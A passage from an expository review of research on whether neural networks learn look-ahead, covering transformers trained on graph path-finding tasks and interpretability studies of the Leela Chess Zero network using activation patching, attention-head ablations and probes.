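| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Reversal works because it removes the need for look-ahead: each node is then the parent of the one just written. Training with dummy tokens does require look-ahead, because the model has to compute the whole arm before it can output the first node. During this training, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model learned to work backwards from the goal, as the tree network did. The method was fragile, however. The smaller transformer learned only the easiest star this way, and Mamba learned none.

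Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and leave open whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### What decides whether look-ahead is learned

Brinkmann's network also learned by predicting the next node of a path, so teacher forcing alone cannot explain the failure on stars. A star has one fork, at the greatest distance from the goal, whereas a tree can have forks all along the path. The tree training data therefore include decisions one edge from the goal, two edges from it, and so on, and learning to climb one edge helps the network learn to climb two.

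A direct comparison by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) supports this. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, they trained transformers on two-armed stars and on binary trees that branch at every intermediate node. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the stars stayed at 50% however much data they used, while accuracy on the trees rose with more data and larger models.

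Unlike the stars, the trees also block the Clever Hans cheat, which could be the real reason. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, separated the two explanations by making small changes to the star task while keeping teacher forcing. Small stars became learnable when the training mixed arms of different lengths, or when the stated goal could be any node on the arm instead of the last one. Both changes leave the cheat available but add easier versions of the same problem. Randomly hiding some of the previous nodes also helped. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs examples that break the task into smaller tasks, and that blocking the cheat is unnecessary. None of these changes worked reliably on larger stars.

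*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) shows how much the easy examples matter by removing them completely. The researchers trained each model on stars with arms of a single length and asked only for the first node. They counted a model as succeeding at a given length if it beat chance for at least one of the numbers of arms they tried. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch succeeded with arms of three edges but not four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. This fits the earlier failures, since the shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four edges. After fine-tuning, the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five edges. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven from a few examples in its prompt, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Seven is a lower bound for GPT-5.4 because the researchers could not fine-tune it.

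Transformers are limited mainly by the difficulty of learning the method. Language models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight edges never beat chance, while models trained on arms of five edges could handle up to eight at test time. An eight-layer transformer could climb seven edges if it climbed one per layer, as Brinkmann's network does, but the eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained did not learn to handle arms of four edges.

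In principle, depth allows much more than that. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of three or more, can search a graph 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead. That is nine edges for six layers and 33 for eight. The distance grows so fast because each extra layer can join stretches of path that earlier layers assembled, as the registers do in the tree network.

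Networks can learn such merging from the right training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs to predict the next node on the way to a goal. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. They therefore built a training set in which every distance up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A network trained on that set was nearly perfect at all of those distances.

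At each node's position, the transformer stored the set of nodes reachable from that node, or the set of nodes that could reach it, and successive layers merged these sets. The researchers found this pattern in almost all the examples they analysed and did not find it in an untrained network. A network trained on distances up to 12 also worked at distances of 13 and 14, but no further.

A network can be highly accurate on graphs like those it was trained on without having learned a general method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two-layer transformers learned to report which nodes of a random graph were connected, and were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. When the graphs consisted of two separate chains or two separate clusters, the transformers got almost none of them entirely right.

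The training objective matters as well as the data. Huang and colleagues trained models to predict several future tokens at each position, although the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy on the two-armed stars from 50% to 100%. They proved why this happens in a simplified two-layer model with paths of three nodes. The extra token there is the goal, which is already in the input, so predicting it trains the first layer to find the goal. The second layer then only has to find the edge that ends at the goal. Training on only the next token pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal.

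The benefit extended to other puzzles. On 3-SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. Objectives of this type may hurt performance on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several of them made a model worse at predicting the next token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the objective the same but changed the text, inserting a later node of the path as a subgoal before the path itself. Models trained this way could solve stars with longer arms.

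Adding parameters has helped less consistently. It improved accuracy on Huang and colleagues' trees and raised the limit for Xu and colleagues' models from three edges to five. But when Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks of fixed width on increasingly large graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger models needed no less training to find the solution.

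Writing out the steps removes much of the difficulty, because each step then needs only a short computation. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path up from the goal before answering, the models solved problems with arms of 20 edges after only 20 training updates. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two-layer transformers can learn a full depth-first search from suitable written examples. In this search, the model follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another, so it must also track which nodes it has visited. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, transformers with only three layers learned to write such searches, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew.

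## Leela Chess Zero: evidence of future moves

Chess has no stated goal square and most positions allow many moves, whereas the path-finding network received its goal in the input and only one edge led up from each node. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine whose neural network plays strongly even with a single forward pass per move. Jenner and colleagues tested whether that network represents later moves in a line of play and uses them to choose the current move.

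One of their puzzles serves as the example throughout. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4, and the knight move is good only because this rook move follows.

### A network distilled from search

Leela's developers adopted the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network outputs move probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss (the value). In normal play, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search runs the network on many positions before choosing a move.

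Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes the search as a series of visits. Each visit starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

until it arrives at a position that is new to the search. Q is the average value of the positions already evaluated beyond the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and N_total is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The network evaluates the new position, and the search then updates Q and N along the whole path. Moves that have led to good positions attract more visits, and so do moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried.

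In the example, the first visits to the knight move may return a poor value, because White has given up a knight. Once a visit continues through the pawn capture and the rook move, it reaches checkmate, which the search scores as a win without using the network. Q for the knight move then rises, and most later visits go through that move. If the move gets 540 of 600 visits, its share is 0.9.

For each position, the policy learns to match the share of visits that went to each legal move, using a cross-entropy loss (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The value output learns from the final result of the game. The games come from self-play, so the network does not learn to imitate human moves.

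The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised distillation from an earlier model's searches. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the network learns from searches that it guides itself, and the network and searches improve together.

Newer versions of Leela learned the same way. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on stored games in which another network had searched 600 positions per move. In early experiments, their models became about equally strong whether the searches came from a transformer or an older type of network, which suggests that the strength of the search matters more than the type of network used. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also describes a released Leela network as trained by supervised distillation, and distinguishes it from networks that learn a conventional engine's evaluation of each move.

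The best-known network of that other kind is from *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024). They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional engine that relies more on search than Leela does. Their network resembles Leela in architecture and strength, but it has to run once for every legal move, while Leela's policy scores all moves in one forward pass.

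### One vector per square

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, each with 24 attention heads. They report that it has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million. The network represents each square as a vector of 768 numbers.

The input vector for each square encodes the piece on it and some general facts, such as castling rights. The encoding marks each piece as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, and turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. Othello-GPT had to learn a similar encoding. Leela's input also lists, for each square, the other squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move, so the network did not have to learn this part of the geometry of chess.

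The policy scores a move using only the final vectors of the squares the piece moves from and to. The network turns each square's final vector into a "source" vector and a "target" vector. The knight move's raw score is the dot product of the source vector for the knight's current square and the target vector for g6. Promotions need extra steps, but every other move is scored this way.

From this design, Jenner and colleagues could guess where to look. If the network keeps information about the present move on the squares involved, it might do the same for future moves. Information about the rook's later move would then be on d4 or h4. The researchers could also examine how information moves between squares. Each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

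The network has a component called smolgen that adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that smolgen was added because distant squares should exchange less information in a closed position, where pawns block the lines, than in an open one. Smolgen makes it hard to explain why a head attends to a particular square, but the experiments require only the resulting weights.

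The original network also receives the seven previous positions, which an artificially altered board does not have. Jenner and colleagues found that this history usually had little effect on the network's output but sometimes changed it a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without the history, which did not reduce its playing strength.

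### Strength without search

Without search, Leela plays the move with the highest probability under its policy. A bot that played this way with a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on the website Lichess. Jenner and colleagues place this clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues later ran the network from Jenner's study as a bot that played only other bots. Its ratings ranged from 2099 to 2306, depending on the time limit.

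Sandmann and colleagues also measured this network's strength in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. Monroe and colleagues used the same puzzles for a newer Leela network and for the one trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Both groups tied their Elo ratings to figures from Ruoss and colleagues, so the ratings are roughly comparable:

| Network | Learned from | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
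| Leela, the version in Jenner's study | Search visits | 2268 | 88.6% |
| Newer Leela, 191 million parameters | Search visits | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | 94.2% |

The puzzle scores favour the last network somewhat, because it evaluates each legal move separately. According to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), choosing moves by value rather than by policy typically adds about 150 Elo points to a network's puzzle performance.

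Leela's strength gave Jenner and colleagues a reason to test it for look-ahead. They suggested that Ruoss and colleagues' network might also have learned look-ahead, but did not examine that network.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Because even human players judge many positions without calculating, Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple patterns were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. In these puzzles, only one move keeps the advantage at each of the player's turns. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line for both sides, and all the lines they used had at least three moves.

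A much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters served as a filter. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

In the example, the weak network had to assign low probability to the knight move and the rook move but high probability to the pawn capture. The full network had to assign high probability to both of White's moves, each in a separate forward pass on the position before that move. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, met these criteria. Most of the others were excluded because they were too easy.

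The experiments need the second condition, although it may look like a way of selecting favourable results. When the network solves a puzzle, the researchers know which future moves to look for, but when it fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. The third condition leaves only one likely future. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could predict it reliably from the starting position.

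### Choosing the altered board

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed small changes to the board that spoil the best move because of what happens after it is played. Removing White's knight would also have spoiled the move, but for an obvious reason.

They generated a few hundred candidate positions for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it reduced the full network's probability for the correct move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often worked by creating another excellent move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

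In the example, the changed square is h6. This square is on the same file as h4, so the change probably prevents the rook's checkmate while still allowing the knight to move to g6.

This method is automatic, and Jenner and colleagues did not adjust its thresholds to improve their results. However, it finds changes that a tiny network misses, and a larger network could notice some of these without look-ahead, by recognising subtler patterns in the current position.

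### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board, one square in one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell.

In the example, the most important square changed with depth. It was h6, where the boards differed, in an early layer; h4, where the rook would land on the third move, in the middle layers; and g6, where the knight would land on the first move, in late layers. The early and late results are expected, because the boards differ only at h6 and the final score for the knight move depends directly on g6. But nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter for the knight move.

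The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that one, the first move's target and the changed square. These largest effects averaged 0.55. This control is demanding because it picks the most important remaining square separately for each puzzle, while the solution fixes the third move's target in advance.

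An average fall of 1.88 would lower a probability of 50% to 13%, but the effect varied widely between puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told podcast host Daniel Filan that the interventions had essentially no effect on some puzzles, even after the filtering. In others, a small intervention reduced the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, or sometimes much less. Jenner thought many of the null results were reasonable when examined one by one, but acknowledged that this might not convince readers.

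The target of the second move, Black's reply, had little effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but offered two possible explanations. First, the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may have needed little information about it. Second, removing the opponent's best reply may leave the first move looking just as good. If the network ignored the pawn capture, White's knight would seem safer on g6. Without the rook move, however, White would have given up the knight for nothing.

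In the example, the first two moves both land on g6, so patching that square cannot separate their effects. Jenner and colleagues also examined puzzles in which the two moves land on different squares. The second move's target square was not important in those puzzles either, so the overlap does not explain the result. They also do not know why the network appears to store information mainly on the square where a piece will land and not on the one where it starts.

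### One attention weight in L12H12

If information about the rook move is on h4 in the middle layers, some component has to move it to g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move. To find that component, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

Jenner and colleagues noticed that in this head the first move's target square often attended strongly to the third move's target square. In the example, g6 receives information from h4. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight between the two target squares was the largest of the head's 4,096. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although everything happens within a single forward pass.

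When they then set that one weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, since the third move's target square matters most in layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square matters most after layer 12.

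This is the most specific causal evidence in the study, because the intervention removes only one of about 1.5 million attention weights. It identifies one way the third move affects the first, but probably not the only one. In most puzzles, removing this weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, and in some positions the network may not need it.

### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

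Looking ahead also requires working out what a future move would achieve. In the example, a rook on h4 is useful only because of what it attacks from there. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network works this out with heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. They inspected the attention patterns and found 78 such heads among the network's 360, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads are spread through all 15 layers.

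The existence of such heads is weak evidence for look-ahead, because they are useful for simpler purposes, such as finding which pieces are under attack now. The input also lists which squares are a move apart. In a newer network, Leela Chess Zero's developers found that most heads matched the moves of some piece. One of these heads seemed to mistakenly treat a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away, perhaps because a black bishop could move to f6. The developers concluded that the head probably relies on a rule of thumb that usually works.

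Jenner and colleagues tested the role of these heads by blocking information from the third move's target square. In the example, they would block what the rook heads carry from h4 to every square except d4, where the rook starts. The exception lets the network still represent the rook move itself, while the block hides the move's consequences. This removes 63 attention weights in each of the 29 rook heads, or 1,827 in total.

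The test used only puzzles whose principal variation continued beyond the third move, so that there were later consequences to work out. The example puzzle ends in checkmate on the third move, so it would not have been included. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other piece types, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

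This effect was much more widespread than that of the single weight in L12H12, as expected from a broader intervention. The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, because the effect depended on both the right square and the right type of piece. But the test does not show exactly what the heads calculate. Jenner and colleagues left out kings, queens and pawns because their puzzles contained too few king moves, pawns move differently when they capture, and the network seemed to handle queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

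### Reading out the third move

The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter, and the squares' positions link them to a future move. A probe can test directly whether the activations encode that move. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the attention head L12H12, which compares the vectors of two squares to determine how strongly one attends to the other.

Let h_y be the vector of square y after a given layer. Let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the first and third moves, and s₃ the square where the third move starts. The probe first predicts where the third move will land:

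Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. The dot takes the dot product of the two shortened vectors, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. In the example, t₁ is g6, and a correct probe gives h4 the highest score.

A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, predicts where the third move starts:

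Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y [(U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′]

Given h4, it should choose d4. During training, the second probe received the true t₃, but in testing it used the first probe's prediction.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target square mostly rose with depth, peaking at 92% after layer 12. Probes on the randomly initialized copy were right 15% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a random choice among 64 squares, so the raw board and the first move's target already help the probes somewhat.

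Such a high score is possible because each selected puzzle has a single best line that the network is known to play correctly. In ordinary positions, the third move often depends on the opponent's choice. In the interview, Jenner called the probe, taken alone, "very suggestive" but hard to interpret.

An informal attempt to intervene on the network using the probe was inconclusive. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made the network play worse, but that random changes could do as much damage. The researchers had no experiment in which adding a direction made the network switch to a move they had chosen. Editing the board representation in Othello-GPT had produced that kind of controlled change, whereas the interventions on Leela mainly show that its preference for the correct move can be destroyed.

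### What the combined evidence supports

Jenner and colleagues base their case on the agreement between three kinds of evidence, which have different weaknesses. A probe can decode the third move, so its result is plainly about a future move, but it does not show that the network uses the information. Interventions show that the third move's target square matters for the first move, and that information travels from that square to the square where the first move lands. These results show that the network uses the information, but showing that it concerns a future move requires a further argument.

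These experiments together support the third of the five claims set out earlier, that a representation of a future move shapes the present choice. The patching result comes closest to meeting the test for that claim. Patching in activations from a board on which the correct move no longer works lowers the probability the network gives that move. None of the experiments shows that the network compares several lines of play, so they do not establish search.

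Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they measured the value output's log odds of winning instead of the policy's log odds of the best move. The same squares and attention weight mattered. The policy and value outputs share almost the entire network, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that information about the third move affects the network's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move.

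Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analyses on 23,601 solved puzzles, using the original network with its game history. They reported slightly different thresholds for the weak network: less than 5% for the player's first move and more than 70% for the opponent's reply. As before, the first move's target became more important than the third move's target after layer 11, and the probe reached 90%. The findings therefore do not depend on the extra training that removed the need for a game history.

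The filtering limits how far the findings extend. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% in the original set. This usually means the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the example. Sacrifices are probably hard for the weak network, so the filter selects them.

In the other 17% of puzzles, most effects followed the same pattern but were generally much weaker, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. L12H12 was an exception to the pattern. Removing its other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the one between the third and first targets, so the head may do something different in these positions.

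The experiments also do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the puzzles are rare positions that it solves and a weak network does not. Jenner guessed in the interview that some look-ahead always takes place, because a network probably cannot switch off a circuit completely, but that it often makes no difference when simpler cues already give the right answer.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a precise account of the algorithm. Their experiments do not show whether the network works backward from an attractive checkmate to a move that prepares it, or forward from possible first moves to what follows each. They also note that they chose unusually complex positions and that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Later work includes Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which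 examines lines of up to seven moves and alternative lines, and a study by Sandmann and colleagues of cases in which the network finds the right move in its middle layers but then plays another.

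## Leela Chess Zero: depth, alternatives and the pattern-recognition objection

Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along a single line of play, up to its third move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to the same Leela network, looking for look-ahead to later moves and for signs that the network compares alternative lines.

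Longer lines vary in where their moves land, and Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects when the first two moves land on different squares, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by landing square. Each move gets a digit. The first landing square is 1, a move to a new square gets the next unused digit, and a move to an earlier square repeats that square's digit. The previous section's example, in which a knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it there and a rook moves to h4, is a 112. A line whose three moves all land on different squares is a 123. In an 11223, the opponent twice captures the piece that the player has just moved, and the fifth move lands on a new square.

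### The fifth and seventh moves

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the square where the fifth move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended on how the last three moves were related, and the third move followed the same order in shorter puzzles:

| Last three landing squares | What happens | Third move | Fifth move | Effect of patching the last square |
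|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

For the seventh move, Cruz used a separate set of about 2,200 puzzles. The effect was small in most groups. It was still weakest for the ACC pattern, but was now about equal for the other two.

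In the group 1123456, probes also became less accurate the further ahead the move was. For the seventh move, a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a randomly initialized network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Part of the decline may come from the choice of puzzles. The filter for this set required Leela to find only the first three moves of the line, so the network may have represented a different seventh move, or none.

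In group 12345, the probes located both players' moves with high accuracy, although the fourth move was harder to find than the fifth. Yet patching the square of either opponent move, the second or the fourth, had no significant direct effect in any group where that square was distinct from the player's. As with the second move in the original study, the activations contain information about the opponent's replies, but the interventions do not show how the network uses it.

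### A head that responds to a pattern of squares

The attention head L12H12 carries information to the first move's square from the third move's square and from those of later moves. When Cruz set single attention weights to zero in 11223 puzzles, removing the weight from the fifth move's square to the first's had a large effect. In a few groups of seven-move puzzles, removing the weight from the seventh move's square to the first's had a small effect.

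Cruz proposes that the head responds to the pattern AAC anywhere in the line, less to ABC, and not at all to ACC. An 11223 line contains AAC twice, in moves 1 to 3 and in moves 3 to 5, and the head relies mainly on the later occurrence. It also carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's. Both transfers happen in the same layer, so information about the fifth move can reach the first move's square without passing through the third's.

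If the network had learned a separate rule for each distance, there would be no reason for one head to treat moves 3 to 5 like moves 1 to 3. But the proposal has exceptions. In a 12334 puzzle, which ends in AAC, the head carried information from the third move's square instead of the fifth's. In two groups of seven-move puzzles, the head seemed to connect squares that Cruz could not identify.

The head L12H17 also carries information from the third move's square to the first's in several groups of five-move puzzles. It matters more when the line does not end in checkmate, while L12H12 matters more when it does. Puzzles of the forms 122 and 123 do not depend strongly on any single head. The network therefore seems to have several partly specialized mechanisms, some of which work at more than one distance.

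### Two lines at once

To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which it was torn between two first moves, each with a predictable continuation. From Lichess's collection of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met the conditions, which included the following:

- The network gave each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either one, it gave a single reply at least 70%, and then a single third move at least 70%.
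- The two first moves and the two third moves landed on four different squares.
- One of the two lines was the principal variation, and it did not end in checkmate.

Cruz altered each board so that the first moves of both lines, A and B, were still legal but the network rated them much lower, then patched one square at a time from the altered board into the original. Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and the same held with the lines reversed. This was expected, because the network scores a move directly from the squares involved. A more informative result is that patching the square where B's third move lands often raised the log odds of A's first move, and patching the square where A's third move lands often raised the log odds of B's.

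Jenner described a way the network could look ahead without search. It would follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a safe move without examining what comes next. Cruz's result counts against this account in these puzzles, because the later moves of both lines affect the network's choice.

The network may compare the two lines only in its output, so the result does not establish that it searches. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A's first move more probable. If each has a probability of 50% and B's raw score falls by 1, A's probability rises to 73%, even though its own score is unchanged. Two familiar patterns, each supporting its own first move, would therefore produce the same result. Evidence of search would also have to show that the network generates the two lines and evaluates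 where they lead. L12H12 carried information within each line but hardly any between them, which is consistent with the lines being processed separately.

The sample is also small. Cruz reports the patching results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects were clearest in groups that fit the pattern L12H12 responds to.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that used the network's value output, which avoids the problem of probabilities having to add up to 1. In a few hand-made puzzles, two different first moves led to checkmate. Intervening on one of them left the network's evaluation high, while intervening on both made it drop by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if the network treats either mate as sufficient to win. But it could also happen if two patterns both raise an evaluation already near its maximum, so that losing one makes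 little difference. Jenner and colleagues never ran the test on a large set of puzzles.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves separately. They approximated each layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the network's two preferred moves, they then identified the 100 most influential features. The two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where the network was confident and 8.39% where it was uncertain.

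Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, but they note that it also fits the design of the policy output, which favours separate features for each move whether or not the network looks ahead.

### The pattern-recognition objection

A network might also recognize tactics that last several moves without working through the moves. The commenter p.b. raised this objection under Jenner's LessWrong post about the study, using the knight move to g6 as the example. A network could learn from many games that this move is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as that the move fails if a black bishop can drop back to h6 to block the check or if a black knight guards h4.

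A network that had learned all this would need information about h4 to judge the knight move. Damaging its representation of that square would make the move less likely, and a probe could learn to find the rook's destination. In p.b.'s view, the experiments on Leela therefore cannot distinguish look-ahead from the recognition of multi-move patterns, even in principle. The two differ in how the network gets the information. A look-ahead algorithm combines general abilities, such as predicting moves and judging positions, so it should work on combinations it was not trained on, whereas a pattern and its exceptions have to be learned from many examples.

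Jenner replied that the two are ends of a spectrum. A network could learn the rule about h4 for those exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for rook mates anywhere on the board, or for threats against a queen as well as a king. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and argued that some of its mechanisms for considering future moves, mainly the attention heads, work across a broad range of positions. Cruz's results for L12H12 strengthen that argument, because the same head works at different points in a line, but Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

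According to p.b., looking ahead differs from pattern recognition, however broad the pattern, because it involves working out what follows from a position. It can therefore give near certainty even about a checkmate that has never occurred before. To test which one a network uses, p.b. proposed training it both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with all examples of one tactic removed from the checkmate data but not from the move data. A network that looks ahead could predict the mate by playing the tactic through internally, while one that relies on patterns would have learned the moves but not that they lead to mate.

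Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow tactic even without explicit search, because both predictions would share most of their computation. Jenner was much less sure about a broad class, such as all back-rank mates.

### A test on composed problems

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, then tested Leela on chess problems made by human composers, which are often built to defeat intuition. The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. After removing those with invented rules and checking the rest with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins. In many of these White was winning easily and the difficulty lay in finding the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were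 mates in fewer than ten turns.

The test compares Leela's move choice with its value output. If the network chooses the right first move because it has calculated the mate, its value output should also give White a high chance of winning. The value output may not reflect the win if the network chooses the move because the move fits a pattern.

The network chose the right first move in just over half the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, whereas a player or program that calculates would find deeper mates harder. Its predicted chance of winning was around 40% at every depth for the mates it solved and around 30% for those it failed, so it was only slightly more confident when it found the right move. Even in solved problems, the average predicted chance of winning fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material.

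The result for deeper mates is the weakest part of this evidence. p.b. suggests that composers of short problems have to put the surprise into the first move, which would make short mates harder to guess. Long mates may also lie beyond any look-ahead the network has. A mate in four ends on the seventh move, counting both players' turns, by which point Cruz's effects have almost disappeared. The network's lack of confidence is harder to explain, because it also occurs on short mates that should be within its range.

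In reply, Jenner suggested that these problems were so hard that Leela often could not work out the position at all, and found many of the first moves by luck because they happened to look natural. If so, a correct first move would be weak evidence that the network had found the win. Jenner and colleagues had filtered their own puzzles with a weaker network to exclude those whose first move could be guessed this way. p.b. had considered such a filter but worried that critics would say it selected problems that such networks are bad at.

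On the filtered puzzles, interventions on the third move affected both the value and policy outputs, so the two outputs draw on the same information there. They can still disagree. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles in which a middle layer favored the right move but the network played a different one. In 97.0% of them, the value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move played. A mismatch between the outputs therefore doesn't reliably show what the network has computed.

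Lin and colleagues describe a position that fits p.b.'s account better. White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a different capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A network that tried each move and checked for mate would play it with or without that pawn. The example would be weaker evidence if the other moves also won, because Leela's training does not specifically reward the quickest win.

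Jenner and p.b. disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner considers it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner also reports, from informal observation, that the mechanisms found in the puzzles are much less common in random positions. Similarly, p.b. considers the results compatible with a network that relies mostly on patterns and is occasionally helped by look-ahead. But p.b. believes the composed problems rule out a substantial role for calculation, while Jenner thinks they are too unusual to support that conclusion.

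### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Both accounts predict similar behaviour in familiar positions, so the most useful tests would put the network in unfamiliar situations. Cruz suggests positions absent from the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. p.b. suggests further training on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A network with a general look-ahead algorithm should adapt to helpmates much faster than one relying on stored patterns, most of which would no longer apply. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search, so a positive result would be hard to interpret.

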